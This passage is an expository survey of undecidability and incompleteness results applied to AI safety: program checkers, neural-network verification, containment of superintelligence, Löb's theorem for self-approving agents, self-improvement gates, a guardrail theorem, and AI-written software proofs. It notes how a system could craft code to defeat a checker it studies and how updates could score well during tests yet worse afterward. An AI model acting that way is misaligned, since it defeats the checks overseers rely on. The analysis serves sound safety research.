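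Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a program against each. The checker that simulated the full T steps was always right and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong at every limit. One of them simulated only the first half of the allowed time, and the program written against it opened the safe three steps later.

A pre-check that is always right can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. A similar limit applies to programs with m bits of memory. Their safety is decidable, but an always-correct checker may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps, and it needs about as much memory as the programs it checks.

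### What a checker can still guarantee

A checker can be fast and sound if it is allowed to refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that the checker *must* approve from those that it *may* approve. The checker then needs a set of programs that includes every program it must approve, contains no unsafe ones and has a membership test that always finishes. For example, it might approve only programs that load a number and return it, which anyone can recognize from their text.

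Some widely used systems already make this trade. Linux's verifier for eBPF programs, which extend the operating system's kernel, rejects any program it can't prove safe. The Ethereum blockchain charges for every computing step, so each transaction has a time limit.

Simple criteria can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a program with three to five states. The criterion "contains no forbidden operation" approved 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the share of safe models approved by the criterion "publishes nothing" fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. An exact method could have classified all of these models, so the safe ones were rejected because the criteria were crude, not because of undecidability.

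A sandbox blocks forbidden operations as they happen, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. But Kang and Kim point out that it blocks only what passes through it, so its users need to know that every route out is covered. If they can list all the routes, they can check each one. Otherwise they again have to prove a universal negative, this time about the sandbox instead of the program.

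### How often random programs cause trouble

The theorems show that hard programs exist, but not how common they are. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran each one for a limited number of steps to test whether it was safe. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe almost immediately. The table shows how many of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions passed the test.

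| Length of test | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

At 64 steps, the test missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and at 128 steps it missed none.

Longer runs did not remove an error in the tests for confidentiality. At every limit from 64 steps upward, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the rule, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Each published the same endless list for both secrets, but faster for one than for the other, so the lists differed in length whenever the test stopped.

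These rates probably understate the difficulty. Pérez-Acle excluded programs whose behavior none of the methods could settle, and these are likely to include the hardest cases. Random strings of up to 24 instructions also have little in common with the code an AI assistant writes. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them. A system that is trying to get its code approved and can study the checker may construct such cases.

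### Searching harder

Kang and Kim's theorem about failed searches shows that any AI system that searches for violations and eventually stops searching will miss infinitely many unsafe programs, even if it was trained on every known exploit. Its failure to find a violation therefore doesn't prove that a program is safe. If the system missed only finitely many unsafe programs, somebody could add a list of them, and the combination would decide which programs are unsafe, which no algorithm can do.

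Their proof that this question is undecidable uses the same construction as the first row of the table above. They assume that at least one program violates the specification, and that running another program first neither causes a violation nor prevents the one that follows. Ordinary rules such as "never leave the sandbox" meet both conditions.

A failed search can still be good statistical evidence about programs drawn in the same way as those already tested. Every unsafe program in Pérez-Acle's sample opened the safe within 128 steps, but somebody can write a program that waits until step 129.

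### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice used the halting problem to prove that almost every question about what programs compute is undecidable. Some properties depend only on which output a program gives for each input, and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can always decide which ones have it.

Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let r be some program that has it. The proof again uses a new program that runs M first, and then does whatever r does. The new program has the property if M halts, because it then behaves like r, and lacks it if M runs forever, because it then outputs nothing. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore decide whether M halts. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the same argument works with a program r that lacks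 it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge function, a program that accepts or rejects any output for a given input. Even then, no method can decide, for every AI program, whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. It is also about the set of all programs, so it doesn't apply to a smaller class whose members can't imitate arbitrary computation. Many learned systems belong to such a class.

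### Which networks are decidable

For a ReLU network that runs once, it is decidable, though NP-complete, whether some input gives a bad output. The same problem can be undecidable for systems that read sequences of any length.

A *recurrent network* reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of internal numbers. Bollig proves that, if the arithmetic is exact, no program can decide for every such network whether some sequence scores at least ½. These networks can imitate machines that move randomly between a few states, for which the same question is undecidable. On a real computer, each number has a fixed number of bits, k. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a network with D internal numbers then has at most 2ᵏᴰ states, which makes the question decidable. With 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, that is up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states.

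*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that transformers with information about word positions can imitate any computer program, given exact numbers and unlimited steps. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies *encoders*, which read a text once and accept or reject it. It shows that no algorithm can determine whether any given encoder accepts at least one text, if texts can have any length and the arithmetic is exact. This remains true if the number of bits used for each number grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

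This limit applies even to very simple transformers, as *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows. Its transformers have two attention layers and no information about word order, so they can only count how often each word occurs. But they can test whether these counts satisfy a polynomial equation, such as x² = 2y² + 1, where x and y are the counts of two different words. Such a transformer accepts some text exactly if its equation has a solution in whole numbers. No program can decide this for every polynomial equation, which answers a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900, so no program can decide for every such transformer whether it ever accepts a text.

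*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) gives similar results for *state space models*, a newer type of network that also reads text one symbol at a time. The table shows when a program can always decide whether some input gets a given answer. PSPACE and EXPSPACE are the classes of problems a computer can solve with polynomial and exponential amounts of memory, respectively.

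| System | Length of input | Arithmetic | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Fixed | Exact | Yes, NP-complete |
| Recurrent network | Unlimited | Exact | No |
| Recurrent network | Unlimited | Fixed precision | Yes |
| Transformer encoder | Unlimited | Exact | No |
| Transformer encoder | Limited | Exact | Yes, NP-complete, or NEXP-complete if the limit is written in binary |
| Transformer encoder | Unlimited | Fixed precision | Yes, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXP |
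| State space model | Unlimited | Exact | No |
| State space model | Unlimited | Fixed precision | Yes, PSPACE-complete or in EXPSPACE, depending on how one counts the bits |

Bergsträßer and colleagues find that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, even with fixed precision, for transformers whose attention heads each pick out a single position. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is more than 10¹⁵⁴ for n = 9. If acceptance were the failure, testers would never find it. It is unclear whether training ever produces such transformers, which need to contain enormous counters.

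Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a deployed language model, because the model has limited precision and can read only a limited amount of text at once. Its safety on all prompts is decidable, but there are far too many prompts to check one by one. GPT-2 small reads up to 1,024 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which gives about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs. Practical verifiers for transformers use approximate bounds instead. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports that these bounds often raise false alarms and presents a method that raises fewer but is somewhat slower.

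Even if a model always stops, an agent built from it may not. Melo and colleagues point out that feeding the model's output back in as input can create a system that never stops. If the agent can also write and run programs and store unlimited data, it can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to it.

### Containment and the trilemma

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from these results in the title of their 2016 paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Guaranteeing containment would then require simulating the superintelligence, which the paper calls infeasible in theory and in practice. Pérez-Acle's program, which runs M and then opens the safe, follows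 their construction.

The paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. Undecidability rules out a general test for safety, but a particular AI system may still be provably safe. People can also contain a system without predicting what it will do, by limiting what it can reach. The result is more relevant when the contained system writes programs that someone has to approve by reading the code, since the system could write them to defeat that check.

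*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all systems, though any two are possible together. An exact verifier is sound and complete but can take exponential time. A single round of bound propagation is sound and fast but leaves some true properties unproved. A program that approves everything is fast and complete, since it never rejects a good system, but it isn't sound.

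Agarwal gives two arguments for the trilemma and calls them independent. The first is that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. For ReLU networks, this is enough to establish the trilemma unless every problem in NP has a fast solution (P = NP).

The second argument is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same outputs on all of them. Agarwal's example is a set of systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that never tries an input between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06.

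But θ is part of the system's code, so a verifier that reads the code can compare θ with 0.05. The verifiers for neural networks described so far all read the weights, which is why they can prove things about infinitely many inputs at once. The second argument therefore applies only to testing from the outside. If P = NP, there would be a fast, sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks, contrary to what Agarwal claims.

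Agarwal's experiment doesn't support the second argument either. Interval bounds certified a network with 32 hidden units on up to 49% of a region and failed on larger parts, but exact verifiers routinely handle the much larger aircraft networks. Agarwal also advises anyone who claims that a system is safe to state which of the three properties they gave up, which inputs the guarantee covers and what it leaves out, and this advice doesn't depend on the experiment or the arguments.

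### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build AI systems in a way that guarantees the desired property, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterward. Their method starts with a few components proven to have the property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. This can produce infinitely many systems, all with the property. The later journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), makes the same argument.

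They emphasize halting above other properties. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts, and so does any finite chain of such networks. If a system always halts and its input has L bits, the question is decidable because one could run the judge function on all 2ᴸ inputs and their outputs, though this would usually take far too much computation.

Their simpler proposal is an output filter. The system computes an output, and the judge function checks it. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system returns therefore passes the judge, whatever the network does. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't require understanding the network. The system may become less useful if the filter often replaces its answers, and the guarantee doesn't rule out bad outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

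For agents, Melo and colleagues add a step counter that, after a set number of steps, forces the system into a final state from which no input can restart it. They suggest keeping the number of steps small enough to check fully, and give 2⁸⁰ as an example. That is about 10²⁴ steps, which would still take a very large amount of computing to check.

The title of the journal version overstates what halting achieves. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned. Halting only makes the question decidable, and Pérez-Acle's result on time limits shows that this may help little. The always-correct checker may have to run the program for the whole time allowed. The filter gives a real guarantee because it is simple to prove, and halting matters mainly because the filter has to wait for an output.

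The filter also judges one output at a time. An agent's actions may each be acceptable but do harm as a sequence, so the judge would have to consider earlier actions too. If the output is itself a program, the judge must decide whether it is safe to run, which is the problem Pérez-Acle started from. A sound judge that always finishes must reject some safe programs, unless whoever wrote them also supplies a proof.

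## An agent that relies on its successor's proofs: incompleteness

*Incompleteness* limits a theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, whereas the halting problem limits any single method that has to judge every program. Some true statements have no proof in the theory. One of them is that the theory is consistent, which is a problem for an AI system that acts only on proofs and tries to hand over to an improved version of itself.

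### Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. T ⊢ A means that T proves A, and T ⊬ A means that it doesn't. Proofs are finite texts, so one can encode them as numbers, and T can express the claim "T proves A" as a statement about numbers, written □A.

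Kurt Gödel's first theorem (1931), in the stronger form that Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that some statement G has neither a proof nor a disproof in T:

T ⊬ G and T ⊬ ¬G

Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program q against a rulebook to show how a true statement can lack a proof. If the rulebook approves exactly the programs that T proves safe, q searches for a proof in T that q never opens the safe, and opens it only if it finds one. If such a proof existed, q would find it and open the safe after finitely many steps. T could then prove that q opens the safe by computing those steps, and would contradict itself. Since T is consistent, it has no such proof, so q never opens the safe.

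Gödel's second theorem is that T can't prove its own consistency:

T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

The argument about q is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves that if T is consistent, q is safe. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that q is safe, which we have just ruled out.

Martin Löb generalized this in 1955:

if T ⊢ (□A → A), then T ⊢ A

T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that T can prove. To see why, write □A for "T proves A", suppose T proves □A → A, and add ¬A to T as an axiom. The extended theory proves ¬□A, meaning that T doesn't prove A. It can also prove that if T doesn't prove A, adding ¬A causes no contradiction, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the extended theory is therefore inconsistent. So ¬A contradicts T, and T proves A. Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is "0 = 1".

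### The successor problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action b only if the theory T proves Safe(b), the statement that b is safe. One action it considers is building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

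Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent first has to prove it safe. It can't list everything the successor will do, because the successor is supposed to find plans that the agent would not have found. It has to argue in general terms:

1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which means that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including driving into a wall.

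An agent that relies on an assistant's proofs has the same problem. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant to search for a proof of A in T, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it can conclude only that T proves A, not A itself. It therefore has to get the proof and check every line, although it knows the proof will pass. Even without an assistant, a short argument may show that T has a proof of A that is far too long to write down, and the machine can't act on that either.

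The designers could permit the machine to act whenever it has proved □A, and Weaver agrees that this handles both cases. Proof-carrying code works the same way. The kernel runs a program once its proof passes and never proves that the logic behind the proof is sound. The designers assume the logic is sound, and they can build that assumption into the machine's rules.

But the new rule misses some cases, such as a claim about all steps of a run. Suppose the machine has proved that for every n, T proves "step n is safe". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind always allows the machine to conclude that every step is safe. For any number n, take the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If it is true, T can prove it by a finite check, and if it is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that for every n, T proves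 the statement. If T could then conclude that the statement holds for all n, it would have proved its own consistency.

Programmers prove facts about real programs every day, although the general problem is undecidable, so the halting problem doesn't make verification hopeless. The obstacle here is harder to dismiss because it appears when an agent tries to approve a copy of itself, and doesn't depend on a program written to defeat the verifier. But it affects only an agent that has to justify its trust in T from within T. If human designers are willing to assume that T is sound, they can conclude that every generation acting on proofs in T is safe, in the sense that T defines.

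### Weaker theories and an unknown number of steps

The simplest workaround is for the successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, and the chain ends at T₀ after three handovers. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent but T₁ doesn't, so a safety argument that relies on T₁'s consistency is lost at the second handover.

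Starting with a higher theory allows more handovers, but still only finitely many. Combining all of these theories gives a single theory that proves each of them sound. An agent using the combined theory can choose a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that choice fixes the number of remaining handovers.

Benja Fallenstein, also at MIRI, found a way to use the same theory in every generation, known as *parametric polymorphism*. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for a whole number, and no axiom fixes which one. For every statement φ about κ, it has the axiom

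if the theory proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1)

An agent acts only if the theory proves that the next κ steps will be safe. Suppose it wants to hand over to a successor after one step. The successor will act only on a proof that its own next κ steps are safe. The axiom lets the agent infer from such a proof only that the successor's next κ − 1 steps are safe. Adding the agent's own step gives the κ safe steps it had to prove, so it can approve a successor that follows exactly the same rule.

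We can show from outside the theory that its conclusions hold for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the special axiom has no effect, so the theorems are as reliable as those of ordinary arithmetic. If κ is 1, the axiom relies only on what holds for 0, and so on upward. The agents are therefore safe for any number of steps, but the theory can't carry out this argument about itself. The method also doesn't work for liveness properties. A proof that a job will be finished within κ steps would have to hold when κ is 0, which would mean the job was already finished.

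Agents that approve successors similar to themselves are said to *tile*, like floor tiles repeating a pattern. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic facts, and shows that causal graphs with a specific structure are one such environment.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate to the logic, "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. The rules allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The resulting theory proves that all of its own theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. If the original theory of arithmetic is sound, the new one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, so the designers can safely let the machine act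 on assertible statements of arithmetic.

The drawback is that the machine can't conclude that what is assertible is true. It also can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not, because that would bring back a contradiction. The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why both restrictions are needed.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. In some of them, whatever an agent knows is true, which is written □A → A for every A. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows everything, including falsehoods. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

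### Probabilities and limits on proof length

An agent that needs only a high probability of safety can rely on itself more. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, no betting strategy that a computer can carry out quickly can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

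One consequence is a form of self-trust. If the algorithm conditions on its later self giving a statement a probability above 90%, its present probability for that statement is at least about 90%. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm never asserts that its later self is certainly right. But the approximation becomes exact only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems. Small chances of error also add up over generations. If each approval had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of 100 approvals were right would be about 37%.

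*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes something similar for the heuristic estimates that ARC studies as an alternative to proof. An estimator could raise its estimate of X after learning that there is a good argument for a large value of X, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, since the estimator may revise its estimate later. The paper calls this self-trust plausible but doesn't prove that it is possible.

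Another idea is to limit the length of the successor's proofs. Let □ₖA mean that T has a proof of A with at most k symbols. For any particular k and A, T does prove

□ₖA → A

If a proof of that length exists, then T proves A. If none exists, T can prove this by a check of every text of up to k symbols. An agent can therefore trust a successor that uses only short proofs, but establishing trust this way takes time exponential in k.

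Replacing the enumeration with a single short argument that covers every limit at once would give the agent nothing new. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch proved in 2016. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the theorem as follows. Suppose T proves, for all large k, that a statement φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then T already has a proof of φ(k) within k symbols for every sufficiently large k.

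The same result is useful in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called DupocBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, the existence of such a proof would make both programs cooperate. The bounded theorem then implies that the proof exists when k is large, so both programs find it and cooperate. The circularity is harmless here because finding the proof causes the cooperation, but the same theorem is an obstacle for the agent with a successor because proving that an action is safe doesn't make it safe.

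### Successors approved by a test

Most current proposals for self-improving AI don't use proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the obstacle from Löb's theorem and accepts only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. In practice, each update must pass an automated gate, such as a set of tests or a second AI model.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. For any gate, they construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. They also prove that no gate that decides partly at random can err at most a third of the time, and that no program can do the easier task of picking one improvement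 from a list whenever the list contains one.

These are undecidability results, close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues say. They no longer apply if the gate tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time, because it can then run them all. But the guarantee then covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. This could happen if each new version did slightly better during the test and much worse afterward.

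### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, transfer the incompleteness argument to AI systems that answer questions. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
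- It has *human-level reasoning* if, for every problem to which a human has a provable solution, it has some chance of solving the problem too.

They prove that no system has all three. Suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop, and A itself always finishes. As in the proof about the halting problem, take a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A answers that it stops, and stops otherwise. An accurate A can't answer that the program stops, so the program does stop. People who assume that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A has to answer "don't know".

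In this simple version, people don't need the assumption, because they can run the program and watch it stop. The full proof also covers systems that may run forever. It uses a program that has to stop on every input, which no number of test runs can establish, so the human proof depends on A being accurate.

The argument depends entirely on that premise, which the humans may use but A may not. If A also assumed its own accuracy, it would wrongly answer that the program stops. This is the successor problem again, with people in the role of the stronger theory that can establish the accuracy of a weaker one.

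The theorem is therefore not really about a difference between humans and machines. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate can solve the problem as easily as a person can, and a person faces the same limit with a program that waits for that person's verdict and does the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, but the term "human-level" makes it easy to read them that way. Under their definition, a system that proved every theorem in every mathematics journal would still fall short of human-level reasoning because of one program about itself.

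The result extends to safety. If A always finishes and never enters a harmful state, there are programs that people who trust A can prove harmless but A can't. The result also extends to systems that give probabilities. Panigrahy and Sharan show that even if these probabilities can be off by as much as 0.25, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system must always abstain. They note that such a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems.

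### Safety verification and Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A sequence of a million random coin flips almost certainly has a complexity near a million bits, because there are too few short programs to output more than a tiny share of such sequences.

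Gregory Chaitin used this in 1974 to prove a form of Gödel's first theorem. Although most long texts are complex, a sound theory T can prove K(x) > n for a specific text x only if n is below some limit that depends on T. Suppose T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then we could write a program that goes through all proofs in T until it finds one of "K(x) > n" for some x, and outputs that x. The program needs to contain only a description of T, which has a fixed length, and n, which takes about log₂ n bits (about 20 for n = 1,000,000). If the description of T takes 10,000 bits, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would output a text that T proves no program of up to a million bits can output, which contradicts the soundness of T.

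Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this argument to a policy that an AI system has to follow. Here x records one interaction, consisting of the input, the system's output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan assumes that T is sound, that a program can list its proofs, and that a fixed share of all texts of certain lengths comply. By the last assumption, complying interactions can be arbitrarily complex. The theorem is that for large enough n, T proves no statement of the form

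P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is Chaitin's and is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all complying interactions above a given complexity. T fails to prove the combined statement because it can't prove the second half. It may still prove P(x), which is all a safety verifier has to do.

A policy might require a car to stay below 30 kilometers per hour whenever its sensors report a pedestrian within 20 meters. The record of an interaction may include hours of enormously complex camera footage, but a program only has to compare two pairs of numbers to check compliance. If the output complies, a proof in T can follow the program's steps without proving anything about the footage's complexity. The same is true of any policy that a program can check on each output. Hasan's own examples include collision-avoidance constraints and minimum stopping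 distances, which are policies of this kind when they are formulas about a given input and output.

The conclusion can be right for policies that no program can check in this way, but for a different reason. If the output is a program that must never open a safe, the halting problem already rules out a sound verifier that certifies every output that complies.

Hasan recommends that every output come with its own proof of compliance, which is a good idea where such proofs exist. But the theorem already defines a verifier as a program that checks proofs in T. If T had no proof that some output complies, nobody could attach one.

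### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

Hasan's paper builds on one by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2026, NIST announced that Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. A guardrail is any rule or program that blocks unacceptable requests to an AI system, such as requests for bomb-making instructions.

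Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy and the set of all prompts it blocks as unacceptable. This set is infinite because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding a harmless sentence in front. A checker accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. Vassilev proves that for every checker there is a true statement it never accepts, whatever proof anyone submits.

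The true statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is an unacceptable prompt. This is Chaitin's statement again, and the proof uses the same search program. So the checker can't confirm that certain prompts are complex. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but a filter can block a prompt without determining its complexity, and the prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy blocks.

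A simple filter shows that the claim in NIST's announcement doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a chatbot answers a question only if it matches one of 100 approved questions word for word, and refuses everything else. No prompt gets past this finite set of guardrails, so the claim is false for this chatbot. The theorem still holds, because the chatbot blocks infinitely many prompts and the checker can't prove that the most complex of them are complex.

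The search program in the proof also goes through every unacceptable prompt up to a given length, so it needs a way to tell which prompts are unacceptable. Anyone who had a program for that could use it as the filter.

Nobody wants a chatbot limited to 100 questions. A more interesting claim would be that no filter can block every harmful prompt and let every harmless one through. This may well be true for some definitions of harm, such as one where a prompt can contain a program and counts as harmful if that program ever does damage. But a proof would have to use the definition of harm, and Vassilev's does not, since it works the same way for any infinite set of prompts.

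Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a table could list the right decision for each one, though it would be impossibly large. In one of the proof's two cases, short algorithms can output every unacceptable prompt. The statement the checker fails to accept is then false, so the checker is right not to accept it.

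NIST advises companies to keep searching for new attacks, to update their guardrails when they find one, and to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice would be sensible even without the theorem. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate.

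## Software verified by AI: proving the output instead of the model

People can prove that a particular program is free of certain faults, and a large language model can now write such a proof, though nobody can prove that the model never writes a faulty program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries, in a large test carried out with Theorem, a company that specializes in verifying programs.

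### From fuzz tests to specifications

The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). OSS-Fuzz looks for bugs by *fuzzing*. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library. A tool runs the test on huge numbers of generated strings to see whether any cause a crash.

Claude turned these tests into specifications. In simplified form, each one says:

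for every input x that meets the stated conditions, the program does not crash on x

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, reports that Claude proved claims of this kind for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, and a typical one had about 600,000. Nobody had to read them because Rocq, an established proof assistant, checked them.

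The proofs are about instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than source code, so a user doesn't have to trust the compiler that translated the source code into those instructions. Compilers have bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes another Anthropic project, in which researchers using Claude found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and in Linux's eBPF verifier.

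### How a failed proof exposes a bug

Suppose a program decompresses a file into a block of memory with room for r more bytes. It reads a piece of k bytes, writes it to memory and replaces r with r − k. To prove that it never writes outside the block, we can use the invariant that r is the true amount of free space. A step preserves this invariant only if k is at most r. If the program checks this before each write, the proof holds for every file.

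If the check is missing, the proof gets stuck at "k is at most r", and any file with an oversized piece is a counterexample. The error can also disable later checks, because many counters can't hold negative numbers. If r is 3 and k is 4, subtracting k from r makes such a 32-bit counter wrap around to 4,294,967,295, and the program behaves as though it had that much room left.

One bug Claude found was an underflow like this that could cause a write outside the permitted range during decompression. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzing tools mostly try much smaller inputs because those run faster. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files, and a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of certain file operations. It repaired the bugs and wrote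 new proofs for the repaired versions.

The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs whose code is all in one file, running in a simulated Linux environment. Most phones and servers use other processors, and compiling the same library for one of those produces different instructions that need their own proof. A library that returned the wrong picture without crashing would still satisfy a specification like the one above. Anthropic warns that verified software can still have bugs, since each proof covers only specified properties, inputs and assumptions.

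### The human effort this replaces

Until recently, proofs about real software took years. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system core). *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for every line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people knew how to write such proofs.

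The seL4 proof established much more than the absence of crashes, so the 123 libraries are not directly comparable to it. Google DeepMind's work on the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app is a closer comparison. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved several security properties of the compiled code, including forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the verification took four weeks and human experts reviewed every specification.

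The researchers verified a small program built around Signal's library, which handles one-to-one conversations, rather than the whole app (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic components work as intended.

A university team verified Signal's protocol on a much smaller budget. According to Inc. Russia, the team's AI tool needed half a day and less than $500 for a project similar to one that had taken three specialists five months by hand.

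### Why the model does not have to be reliable

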